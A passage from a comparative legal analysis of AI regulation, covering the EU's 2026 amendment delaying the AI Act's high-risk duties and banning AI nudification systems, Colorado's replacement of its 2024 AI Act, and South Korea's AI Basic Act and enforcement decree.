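| Proposal | 19 November 2025 | In Parliament's position of 26 March 2026 |
| Political agreement | 7 May 2026 | 7 May 2026 |
| Publication | 24 July 2026 | 24 July 2026 |
| Application | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for products | 2 December 2026 |

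### Why the dates moved

The Act's duties for high-risk systems are general. For example, a system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these duties into steps that firms can follow and auditors can check, and authorities presume that a system that meets the standards complies. The Commission requested the standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's research service, they missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

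The other official reason was that many governments had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) lists both delays. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, thinks the missing authorities matter more, because standards are voluntary and a firm can show compliance in other ways. Legally she is right. A small firm without standards can still work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means, though this is expensive and risky, whereas nobody can enforce the duties until the authorities exist.

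The Commission had first proposed that the duties for listed uses start six months after it formally confirmed that standards and other support were ready. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) pointed out that nobody knew when that confirmation would come, and advised firms to keep preparing. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) gives the maximum delay as 16 months, which would have made 2 December 2027 the latest possible start.

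Parliament wanted fixed dates, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) reported in March, and the Council agreed. They chose 2 December 2027, the latest date the Commission had proposed, which ruled out an earlier start. This probably made little difference, because the Commission would have had to declare everything ready before 2 June 2027 to bring the duties forward by even one day. That looks unlikely, with only one standard finished by October 2026.

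Under the new dates, the duties for listed uses start more than six and a half years after the April 2021 proposal, and those for products start more than seven years after it. The Commission drafted the rules on hiring software before ChatGPT existed, and they will first apply just over five years after its release. Colorado has also postponed its AI law.

### The scandal behind the ban

Apps that turn photographs of clothed women into fake nudes have existed since at least 2019, when DeepNude appeared. The AI Act of 2024 did not ban them. Its main requirement for most of them was to disclose that the images were artificial, which does little to help the women depicted.

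The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not mention the problem either. Then, around New Year, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. In February, Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes* reported a joint warning from 61 authorities around the world about image generators built into popular social networks. EU governments prepared to discuss two new bans, according to MLex's *EU countries to discuss banning sexual deepfakes, AI-generated CSAM*, and in March Parliament added a ban to its negotiating position. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* described the ban as following "the Grok scandal".

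The law was published about seven months after the Grok scandal and in force after about eleven. That is very fast for the EU, but legislators happened to have a bill to amend the AI Act already before them, and they had to finish it before August because of the high-risk dates. Without that bill, the Commission would have had to draft a new one. The EU's response took more than seven years if the count starts with DeepNude instead of Grok.

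The Act's own review procedure played no visible part. On 20 May, 13 days after the deal, the Commission noted the same gap in its first annual review.

In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a group of European digital-rights organisations calls the harms real and severe but objects to adding bans at the last minute to a bill about technical simplification, when the Act already provides for reviews of prohibited practices. Waiting for a review would have taken longer, since it ends in a report and legislators would still have needed a bill. The organisations make a stronger point about which harms got attention, noting that the Act still permits emotion recognition against migrants, for instance. A legislature that updates its bans after scandals will tend to overlook harms that cause no public anger, such as a wrong decision about a migrant or a job applicant.

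### Foreseeable as well as intended

A ban on systems *intended* to produce such images would have covered apps that companies sell for undressing people. It would have missed Grok, which people use for all sorts of things. The new Article 5(1a) therefore gives two situations in which a provider may not put a system on the market. One is that producing the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose. The other has several conditions, all of which must hold:

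- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the forbidden output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- Users can get that output without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Suppose a general image generator lets a user upload a photograph of a colleague and ask for a nude version. The generator is illegal if it usually produces the image, whatever purpose its provider states, and legal if its filters reliably block such requests. A single failure that can't be reproduced would not make it illegal. But if users find a wording that gets past the filters and start sharing it, the provider has to fix the problem.

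This is much stricter than paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk uses, because excluding the use in the provider's documents is not enough if the system keeps producing the images. BSA's complaint about the limits of technical prevention is partly justified for hiring. A filter can check whether a picture shows a naked person before the user sees it, but a ranking of job applicants is ordinary text that looks much like a ranking of holiday destinations. So legislators could probably extend this approach to other recognisable outputs more easily than to most of the uses in Annex III.

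Providers may still develop the abilities that make the banned output possible, according to one of the amendment's recitals. The ability to draw the human body for a medical textbook, for example, also lets a model draw a naked colleague. Under the same recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. As filters improve, providers will have to improve theirs, without any change to the law. The drawback is that providers can't be sure today exactly how good their filters must be.

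The Commission's guidelines should help with this, but they are still a draft, published on the day the ban took effect and open for comment until 8 January 2027. Providers therefore had to comply before the guidelines were final. Legislators gave this same problem as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

If a user can switch off the safety filter of a downloadable model by deleting a line of code, doing so is arguably not a "significant technical modification", and the provider may have to build its safeguards into the model, for example by removing sexual images from the training data. If the user has to retrain the model with new images, the original provider is probably not responsible. Many cases will fall between these two, and the recital says only that corrective measures should take account of how the provider released the system.

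In April, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) supported the planned ban but called for careful drafting to spare legitimate uses. The final text does this fairly well. A deployer violates the ban only by using a system *for the purpose* of making the forbidden material, so an advertising agency is not liable merely because its image generator has poor filters. The rule on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not given explicit consent. It excludes cartoons and edits that do not make an existing picture more explicit. For child abuse material, the exceptions for police work and for testing a system's safeguards depend on defences in national law, so testers may have less protection in some countries than in others.

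A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that, on the day the ban took effect, the Commission used its powers under the Digital Services Act to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how they keep such apps off their services. Starting with these services is sensible because the maker of a small app may be anonymous or outside the EU, but most people still have to find the app through a store or a search engine.

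### Products already on the market

The high-risk duties begin to apply in December 2027, but Article 111(2) exempts systems that were on the market before the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. The amendment kept this exemption and moved its cut-off date along with the other dates. It also clarified that a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. The bans apply to products already on the market as well as new ones.

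This "grace period", as one of the amendment's recitals calls it, has no end for private companies, so a bank could use an unchanged credit-scoring system indefinitely. Only systems intended for public authorities, such as a welfare office's fraud-detection software, have a final deadline for compliance, 2 August 2030.

The exemption suits products that stay the same for years. Suppose that in October 2027 a recruitment firm starts selling a CV-ranking tool that runs on a general-purpose model rented from another company. On 2 December the tool is exempt. The model company releases a new version in February 2028 and switches off the old one in June, so the recruitment firm has to move its tool to the new version.

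Neither the Act nor the amendment specifies whether replacing the model is a significant change in design. A recital in the original Act treats the phrase as equivalent to "substantial modification", which roughly means a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. That definition is awkward to apply to an exempt tool, which never needed a conformity assessment.

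The model does the ranking, and a new one might put the same four hundred applicants in quite a different order. It would be strange to call that an unchanged design, though the recruitment firm could argue that the tool's purpose, screens and instructions are the same as before. The firm would have a better case after a minor update if it could show that the rankings hardly changed. If a new model does count as a design change, the tool loses its exemption in June 2028 at the latest, after about six months. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers could keep the same version, and the exemption, for as long as it liked.

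This discourages firms from upgrading their models. A firm that switches to a more accurate or less biased model takes on all the high-risk duties, while a competitor that keeps its 2027 model has none. The exemption also worsens the changed-risk mismatch, because a tool whose design stays the same remains exempt even if recruiters come to rely on it more heavily.

Because of the postponement, every high-risk product that goes on sale between August 2026 and December 2027 can also claim the exemption, which would not have covered it under the old dates. For some products, the delay will therefore last many years instead of sixteen months.

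### Safety components and machinery

The other route into the high-risk tier is through product-safety law, and it covers AI that is a safety component of a product such as a lift. The amendment narrows the definition of "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, so systems used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control do not count. However, a component whose failure would endanger people still qualifies, whatever its purpose.

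A lift might have three AI systems. The first predicts which floors will be busy and sends empty cars there, so it is not a safety component. The second is a safety component because it stops the doors from closing on someone's hand. The third adjusts speed and braking to save electricity, but it is also a safety component because a malfunction could injure passengers. The change is therefore smaller than it first looks, and mainly spares firms from worrying about harmless features.

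The same definition applies to the only use listed under critical infrastructure, so legislators changed what Annex III covers without editing its list. As with the new ban, they also added a test based on consequences to the one based on purpose. They added nothing similar for hiring, credit or the other listed uses, where classification still depends almost entirely on intended purpose.

The amendment removes machinery from the AI Act's main high-risk rules. The Commission must instead write equivalent health and safety requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. AlgorithmWatch and its partners object that machinery law deals with physical injury, while AI in a factory can also set the pace of work and monitor the people doing it. The change does not affect the AI Act's Annex III entry on managing individual workers, so that entry addresses part of the concern.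 But a robot that speeds up a whole production line without judging anyone individually might fall outside both sets of rules.

The Commission must also adopt delegated acts by August 2027 that limit particular AI Act duties where other product laws already give equal protection. Legislators thus gave it new powers over the high-risk tier, but they did not let it add area headings to Annex III, which it would need to do to cover AI companions.

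### Delay without repair

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo praises the new ban for fixing a specific problem. She thinks the rest of the amendment mostly provides more time, while the Act's difficulties lie in its design. The standards are unfinished and meant to serve fields as different as healthcare and policing, so a standard that works in one may be useless in another. Few organisations are qualified to assess products under several EU laws at once. Providers waiting for a standard in 2026 may still lack one in December 2027.

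The slow progress on standards since July supports her. She also complains that only a few leading developers can judge confidently whether a model crosses the compute threshold. This complaint is weaker, since every developer knows what training it ran.

Parliament's two lead negotiators defended the law differently. According to the European Parliament, Arba Kokalari told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and promised less red tape. Michael McNamara said the aim was legal certainty while "preserving the AI Act's architecture". The Council also stressed certainty in its announcement, which the EU's diplomatic service republished as *Artificial Intelligence*. Support in Parliament fell between March, when 569 members voted for its negotiating position and 23 abstained, and June, when 423 voted for the final law and 174 abstained.

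The certainty they describe covers only when the duties start. Firms still don't know what most of the standards will require, and they won't know whether some of their products are high-risk until the Commission finishes its guidelines. Even so, fixed dates were better than the alternatives. If the duties had started in August 2026, firms in many countries would have had legal obligations with almost no standards to follow and no authority to ask.

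AlgorithmWatch and its partners see the delay as a loss for people already affected by these systems at work, in public services and at borders. They also criticise the lack of a proper impact assessment. They did win the argument for keeping a registration duty that the Commission had wanted to abolish. Providers that classify their own systems as exempt from the high-risk tier must still enter them in a public database, though the entries will contain less information.

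Jean Monnet Saar, a German website on European law, attributes the proposal's piecemeal character to how the Commission prepared it. Officials held workshops, collected stakeholders' concerns, and drafted a technical change for each. This may explain why the amendment deals far more with overlapping paperwork than with whether the categories fit current AI. Firms that have to comply with a law know where it duplicates other laws, but they have little reason to report a risky use that it leaves out.

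The digital-rights groups' broadest objection is about precedent. They argue that if legislators reopen a law before it applies, powerful companies can treat implementation as "a second chance to weaken rules they dislike". Nobody yet knows whether that will happen again, but a firm deciding in 2026 how much to spend on compliance now has a reason to wait. The amendment asks the Commission to have the standards and guidance ready in time to avoid further delays. If most of them are still missing in the autumn of 2027, legislators will again have to choose whether to delay the rules, and firms that prepared early will have paid twice for doing so.

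## Colorado's law on consequential decisions

Colorado's law treats an AI system as high-risk if anyone uses it to help make an important decision about a person. The EU, by contrast, classifies most systems by the use their providers intended. Under Colorado's test, the same general chatbot can be high-risk when one customer uses it for such decisions and unregulated when another uses it for something else.

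This approach should suit products with no fixed purpose, but legislators replaced the law before anyone had enforced it. Legislators introduced the original bill in April 2024, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The replacement passed in May 2026 and applies from 1 January 2027.

### The 2024 definition

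The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) classifies an AI system as high-risk if it makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in making one. A consequential decision is one that significantly affects whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident gets education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

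An AI output is a substantial factor if it assists in making the decision and is capable of altering the outcome. This includes any AI-generated content about a person that someone uses as a basis for the decision, so the threshold is very low. A ranking of job applicants meets it, and so does a one-paragraph summary of a CV if the employer relies on it.

Deployers of high-risk systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year. They also had to notify people beforehand. If they turned someone down, they had to give that person the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal. Developers, roughly what the EU calls providers, had their own duty of care and had to supply documentation.

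The Act excluded 18 technologies from the high-risk category, including calculators, spell-checkers and chatbots. To qualify, a chatbot had to be subject to a policy against generating discriminatory or harmful content. But no exclusion applied if the technology made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one.

That condition repeats the definition of a high-risk system. A chatbot lost the exclusion if it was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, but otherwise it was not high-risk anyway. The exclusion may have reassured chatbot companies, but it seems to have had no legal effect, whatever their policies prohibited.

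The attorney general could make rules to implement and enforce the Act, for example on documentation, notices and impact assessments. He might have been able to use these rules to explain "substantial factor", but adding a ninth field would have required legislation.

### Two years of revision

Attempts to amend the law failed in the regular 2025 session, and legislators then postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law (Mills 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), and on 27 April a federal court temporarily barred enforcement (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he would not enforce the original law that summer, and an executive order from President Trump challenging state AI laws added to the uncertainty (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*).

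The new bill was under deliberation on 1 May, passed on 12 May and was signed on 14 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the 2024 Act on 1 January 2027 but does not postpone the old duties until then. As of December 2026, the 2024 Act therefore seems to have applied legally since 30 June, although in practice it was "never implemented", as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes in *A view from DC*.

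### What the new definitions change

| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems | Automated decision-making technology: software that processes personal data and produces output that helps decide something about an individual |
| Fields | Eight | Seven, without legal services |
| Link to the decision | The output assists and could alter the outcome | The output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome |
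| Summaries | Count if someone bases a decision on them | Don't count if the tool only summarises or does similar clerical work |
| General chatbots | Excluded unless they are a substantial factor | Excluded if nobody intends them for consequential decisions and their usage policy forbids it |
| Developer | Duty of care, plus documentation | Documentation, only for uses it marketed, configured or contracted for |
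| Deployer | Duty of care, risk programme, yearly assessments, notices, appeals | Notices, explanations, correction of data, human review where commercially reasonable |

Some fields are also narrower. Housing now means leasing or buying a home, and employment covers only work that may create an employer-employee relationship, which probably excludes hiring a freelancer. But the definition now expressly covers decisions about pay, and about prices that could effectively deny someone access.

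The change from "could alter" to "affects" makes the category harder to apply in advance. An employer can judge beforehand whether a score could change its decision, but it can't tell whether the score did until after it decides. The new Act still requires notice before the decision, so a cautious employer will have to notify everyone.

DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and the new law divides liability between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. It also voids contract terms that make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, but a developer can still enforce such a term if the deployer used the system in a way the developer neither intended nor contracted for.

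### Forty rental applications

Suppose a Denver landlord with five employees has 40 applications for a flat. She uploads them to a general chatbot and asks it to summarise each one and score the applicant's reliability out of 100. She reads the summaries, offers the flat to the applicant who scored 91, and rejects everyone else, including a man who scored 54.

Under the 2024 Act, the chatbot is high-risk because the landlord has based a housing decision on its output. It would be high-risk even if she had asked it only for summaries. The chatbot exclusion doesn't help her, for the reason given above.

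The exemption for small firms would probably not cover a landlord who uses a general chatbot to score tenants. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk-management programme and yearly impact assessments, but only if they used the system for purposes that its developer had disclosed to them. The developer of a general chatbot may never have mentioned scoring tenants. The landlord could therefore have to meet both requirements, when she might have been exempt if she had used a purpose-built screening tool.

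The landlord's use would also have created a problem for the chatbot company by making it the developer of a high-risk system. The company's duty of care covered only intended and contracted uses, but the Act did not clearly limit its documentation duties in the same way, so it might have had to explain how it had tested for discrimination in a use it knew nothing about.

Under the 2026 Act, a tool used solely to summarise information for human review is not automated decision-making technology, so the landlord could rely on the chatbot's summaries without opening the applications. Her request for scores goes beyond summarising, so the Act can apply.

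The chatbot is still outside the Act if it meets both conditions of the new exclusion. Its usage policy must prohibit using its output in consequential decisions, and the chatbot must not be "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for such decisions.

If the policy does prohibit this use, the answer depends on whether "a person" includes the landlord. She clearly intends to use the scores in a consequential decision, so if her intention counts, the exclusion again does not apply. If only the chatbot company's intention counts, she escapes the Act by breaking the company's rules, which legislators are very unlikely to have wanted. The Act also defines "developer" and could have used that word here, so a court would probably count the landlord's intention.

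The Act applies only if the scores also "materially influenced" the landlord's decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) would presume that they did if she saw a score before deciding and her decision was consistent with it. The department offered two versions of the test for rebutting this presumption. Under the stricter version, a factor is minimal only if its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental. Under the looser one, a factor can be minimal if other information played a significantly larger role. A landlord who read all 40 applications in full and also glanced at the scores might be covered under the stricter version but not the looser one.

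| What the landlord does | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the chatbot's summaries | High-risk | Probably outside |
| Follows its scores | High-risk | Covered |
| Reads every application and also sees the scores | High-risk | Depends on the final rules |
| Records her choice before seeing any AI output | Probably outside | Probably outside |

Treating summaries so leniently could worsen the changed-risk mismatch, because an applicant can miss out on a home over an omission from a summary if the landlord no longer reads the applications. The department's draft would treat an opinion or characterisation as an inference, so the Act might cover a summary that calls an applicant "unreliable". But the draft also confirms that tools used only for summarising are outside the Act, and it is hard to tell when a summary becomes an opinion.

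Since the landlord followed the scores, she has to notify the rejected man within 30 days and explain the chatbot's role. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, would also require her to give him his score, the personal data behind it and the main reasons for the rejection. If she could not explain these accurately, she would be breaking the law.

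That could be difficult with a general chatbot. She can ask it why the man scored 54, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the score. If this rule stays in the final version, it may do more than anything in the definitions to discourage landlords from scoring tenants with chatbots.

The man can ask her to correct false information, such as an eviction of someone else with the same name, but the Act does not require her to correct the score. He can also ask for human review, but someone else may be living in the flat by then.

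The chatbot company has no documentation duties unless it offered the product for this kind of decision. Even an app maker that builds a tenant-screening product on a general model may struggle to get information about that model. The draft rules tell app makers to obtain the documentation that developers of covered components have created, but a company that supplies a model for general use may not count as a developer under the Act and so may have no duty to create any.

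### Cost, liability and capability

Most of the evidence suggests that legislators rewrote the law because of the burden it would place on businesses. According to Byte Back (2026), critics objected to its broad scope, the potential burdens on firms adopting AI and uncertainty about compliance. The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026) calls the replacement bill business-backed and quotes Governor Polis as saying that replacing the old law would "boost Colorado innovation".

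Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the changes to the report of a bipartisan committee set up amid concerns about overregulation. As signs of those concerns, it cites the Trump administration's efforts to override state laws and the EU's agreement to delay the AI Act. The EU agreement cannot have prompted the bill, because the bill was already under deliberation when negotiators reached the agreement on 7 May. An earlier framework from a state work group, summarised in Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, would also have saved money by letting lenders send one notice to satisfy several laws.

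The text of the new Act supports this explanation. Legislators removed the most expensive duties and added a section on liability. They made fewer changes that look like responses to general-purpose AI. Spreadsheets lose their exclusion if they use machine learning or large language models, the chatbot exclusion now has real conditions, and developers must tell deployers about new versions likely to change a system's results.

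None of these accounts attributes the rewrite to new AI abilities. ChatGPT had been out for almost a year and a half when Polis signed the 2024 Act. Legislators wrote the chatbot exclusion badly, but they had ChatGPT or something like it in mind when they wrote it.

Supporters of the original law worried mainly about secrecy. One of them, quoted in a presentation to the New Mexico Legislature, complained that consumers were "totally in the dark" about software that helped decide who got an apartment or a job. The new law still addresses that complaint by requiring notices, but it no longer requires anyone to check the software for discrimination beforehand.

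The argument about general-purpose tools has since moved to the attorney general's rules. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) wants the attorney general to presume that such tools are outside the Act whenever a human keeps full authority over the decision. This would exempt the Denver landlord, who used scores he was free to ignore. It would also bring Colorado closer to California, whose rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

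### Who can adjust the category now

The attorney general has more power over the category than before and can clarify "materially influence" with presumptions, examples and objective indicators. This lets the office adjust the threshold as people come to rely on AI in new ways. The attorney general still can't add a field, much as the European Commission can't add an area heading to its list.

Legislators wanted some provisions to take effect immediately so that the attorney general could write rules before January. But in what looks like a numbering mistake, the Act brings forward section 1706(6), which concerns who can join a lawsuit, instead of section 1706(5), which contains the power to make rules on "materially influence". This may be why the department's draft also relies on the general rule-making power in the 2024 Act, which ends on the day the rules are due to start.

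The department published its first draft of the rules on 11 August and a revised draft on 6 October, then held a hearing on 26 October. It had not published a final version by early December. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general has promised only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", and the Chamber points out that this promise does not bind him. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

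### Did classifying by decision survive?

Colorado legislators kept a category based on decisions in listed fields when they replaced nearly everything else in the 2024 Act. This category has held up better for general-purpose tools than the EU's intended-purpose test, because classifying a landlord's use of a chatbot doesn't require first deciding what the chatbot is for.

It also works better for agents, such as the one that cut the haulage company's overtime bill by giving slow drivers fewer hours. A significant loss of hours is a loss of pay, so the decision is probably consequential under Colorado's law even if nobody planned it. But the employer must notify the drivers before the agent makes the decision, which is difficult when the employer doesn't know the decision is coming.

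Colorado's new Act also avoids the EU problem of giving firms a reason to keep an outdated model to preserve an exemption. It applies to every covered decision made from 1 January 2027, however old the software is.

The main weakness of Colorado's approach is that actual use is hard to see. A European regulator can read a provider's marketing, but if a Colorado landlord pastes 40 rental applications into a chatbot to score them, nobody outside her office knows. Applicants are unlikely to find out unless she tells them, and they could not sue her under the Act anyway. Only the attorney general can enforce its duties. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for this work for the year to June 2027, based on an estimate that it would need 0.4 extra full-time staff.

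A law about decisions also cannot reach harms that involve no decision, such as a companion chatbot encouraging a teenager to depend on it. Legislators passed a separate Chatbot Safety Act in the same session, also due to start on 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* describes the Act's duties to estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from simulated emotional dependence and respond to signs of suicide risk. Seyfarth, a law firm, notes that the Act covers general-purpose chatbots offered to the public. Like the EU, Colorado now has a second classification, but Colorado's is based on the kind of product rather than the computing power used to train the model.

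## Leaving the categories to the executive: South Korea and Canada

South Korea's government can add a field of decisions to the country's AI law by decree, a power Colorado's attorney general doesn't have under that state's AI law. A Canadian bill of June 2022 would have gone further by letting the cabinet define the whole high-risk category after Parliament had voted.

Powers like these are meant to deal with uses missing from the legal categories. They help much less with systems that have no fixed purpose. Such systems have caused more trouble in South Korea and led the Canadian government to rewrite its bill.

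| Step | South Korea | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 19 separate bills, merged in 2024 | 16 June 2022 |
| First sign of a gap | Autumn 2025, when companies asked who answers for a repurposed general system | The start, since the bill did not define its main category |
| Decision | Act passed 26 December 2024, decree issued 21 January 2026 | Amendments of November 2023, never adopted |
| Application | 22 January 2026, with fines no earlier than January 2027 | None, because the bill died on 6 January 2025 |

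### South Korea's ten fields

South Korea's AI Basic Act made it the second jurisdiction after the EU with a general AI law, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a law firm's summary. Its heaviest duties on particular uses apply to "high-impact AI". A system is high-impact if it could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and someone uses it in a listed field. The translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) gives ten fields:

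- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- health care services
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service
- assessment of pupils up to the end of secondary school

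An eleventh entry covers other areas with a significant impact on life, physical safety and basic rights, "as prescribed by Presidential Decree". The government's power to add areas is wider than the European Commission's, which is limited to the existing area headings. For example, AI companions fit no EU heading, but South Korea's government could add them as a new area if it judged their effects serious enough.

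The words "such as" also leave the field that covers hiring and loans partly open. Lee Keun-woo, a lawyer who explains the test in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), thinks the field could also cover promotions, performance reviews and insurance underwriting. Kang Ji-won, another lawyer, finds the limits less clear. At a seminar described in Kim (2026), *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, she asked whether the field includes insurance pricing, automated investing and personnel decisions other than hiring. A court could settle some of these questions without a decree, but companies have to classify their products now.

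Under the ministry's guidelines, a system in a listed field is covered only if its risk is also serious. That depends on how many people the risk affects, how often it arises, what happens if the system malfunctions and how much a human really intervenes. Lee contrasts software that corrects typing errors in CVs with software that scores and ranks the applicants. Both are used in hiring, but only the second in effect decides whom to reject. He adds that an employer who just copies the ranking can't avoid coverage by putting a person's name on the approval form.

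### Asking the ministry

A company has to decide whether its product is high-impact before offering it. If it can't tell, it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT, which began taking requests online on the day the Act took effect. The company submits a description of the product, an outline of the training data and its own provisional answer. The ministry normally has 30 days to reply and can extend this once by another 30.

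This could help with borderline products. The EU's Act has no general procedure of this kind, so a European provider that misclassifies its product may find out only when an authority investigates. But a ruling describes a product at one moment, so a company that gets an answer in March and changes the underlying model in June has to consider whether the answer still holds.

Companies can also get free advice from a support desk, which doesn't decide whether a product is high-impact. By late September 2026 the desk had received 461 online inquiries, and 117 of them, about a quarter, were about high-impact status (Cho 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Only labelling and notices prompted more inquiries. These inquiries show that companies are unsure about high-impact status, but they don't show how many companies have high-impact products. The ministry does not seem to have published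 any formal rulings.

A company with a high-impact product must manage its risks, be able to explain its main criteria and training data, protect users and name someone to supervise the product. The company must also publish a summary on its website, without trade secrets, and keep records for five years.

The ministry is waiving investigations and fines for at least a year from January 2026, but the duties already apply, as Lee points out. Even after the waiver ends, the largest fine will be 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is trivial for a bank. Corrective orders and bad publicity may matter more.

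### A decree finished the day before

The Act left many details to a presidential decree, a rule the cabinet adopts without a vote in the National Assembly. The ministry released a first draft on 8 September 2025 and collected comments. It published the formal draft on 12 November and took comments until 22 December.

The ministry's announcement, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, describes one rule that came from consulting other parts of government. A company that meets equivalent duties under another law, such as the one on digital medical products, counts as having met them under the AI Basic Act. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but protection in those fields then depends on how good the other law is.

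The decree also sets the compute threshold for a separate set of safety duties at 10^26 operations. The ministry cited California's threshold, which is the same, and the EU's, which is ten times lower. Llama 3.1, at about 3.8 × 10^25, would be above the EU threshold and well below the Korean one. The ministry allowed for further conditions based on technical progress and risk, so the duties may not automatically apply to a model above 10^26. Starting higher than the EU will not keep the threshold from becoming outdated as training methods improve, but the cabinet can change it by amending the decree.

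Critics of the draft made two opposing complaints, which Sangeun Lee (2025), in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, sums up as "effectively unregulated" and "detrimental to competitiveness". IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* makes the first complaint, arguing that the government weakened the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. BSA wanted the government to suspend the duties altogether. It also asked that high-impact duties apply only to finished systems, not to the underlying models.

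MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025) reports that on 24 December the ministry named five contested issues, including the procedure for confirming high-impact status and the definition of an AI business. The government issued the final decree on 21 January 2026 (DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*), and both the decree and the Act took effect the next day. Companies had seen drafts for four months but had the final text for only one day, though the waiver of fines makes such short notice easier to defend.

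The ministry published a draft notice on the duties for high-impact AI in March and another on safety for the most advanced systems in July. Neither was final on 29 October, according to Park (2026) in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*. The ministry is also revising its guidelines on what counts as high-impact. It hopes to publish the revision in January 2027, and by the middle of that year at the latest, according to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026).

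### When nobody "provides" the AI

Suppose the haulage company with 200 applicants for a depot manager's job is in Korea, and its HR manager ranks the CVs with a general chatbot. Hiring is a listed field, and the ranking in effect eliminates most applicants, so this use is probably high-impact. The definition in Korean law refers to where people use a system, so nobody has to work out what the chatbot's maker intended.

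It is much less clear who has the duties. They fall on AI businesses, meaning companies that develop and provide AI or that use someone else's AI to provide a product or service. The chatbot company is one, but it has to classify its product before release, when it may know nothing about the depot manager's job. The haulage company provides transport and uses the chatbot only internally, so it can argue that it is not an AI business.

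Kang raises the same problem with a bank that builds its own software to assess loans. The bank could argue that it provides customers only with loans and uses the AI internally. If this reading is right, the bank also has no duty to tell applicants about the software, and applicants who don't know about it can hardly challenge its result. The decree makes this reading easier to defend because it exempts AI used solely for internal business from the duty to notify people. Kang does not accept that the bank is exempt, but she wants the law to rule out that reading.

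By contrast, the Federation of Korean Industries, the country's main big-business lobby, has requested 19 changes, one of which would treat internal office AI more lightly than products sold to customers. This lighter treatment would not cover high-impact uses, so the bank would still have duties. The federation also says that a company that turns another's general-purpose product into a high-impact service should manage the risk. CCIA (2025) had made a similar request while the ministry was drafting the decree.

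This is close to the EU's rule on repurposing and has the same weakness, since the company that changes the use often can't examine the model. Under Korean law, developers only have to make an effort to give their customers information. The federation wants to make this a firm duty and, in exchange, let companies publish less on their websites, which would give customers more information and the public less.

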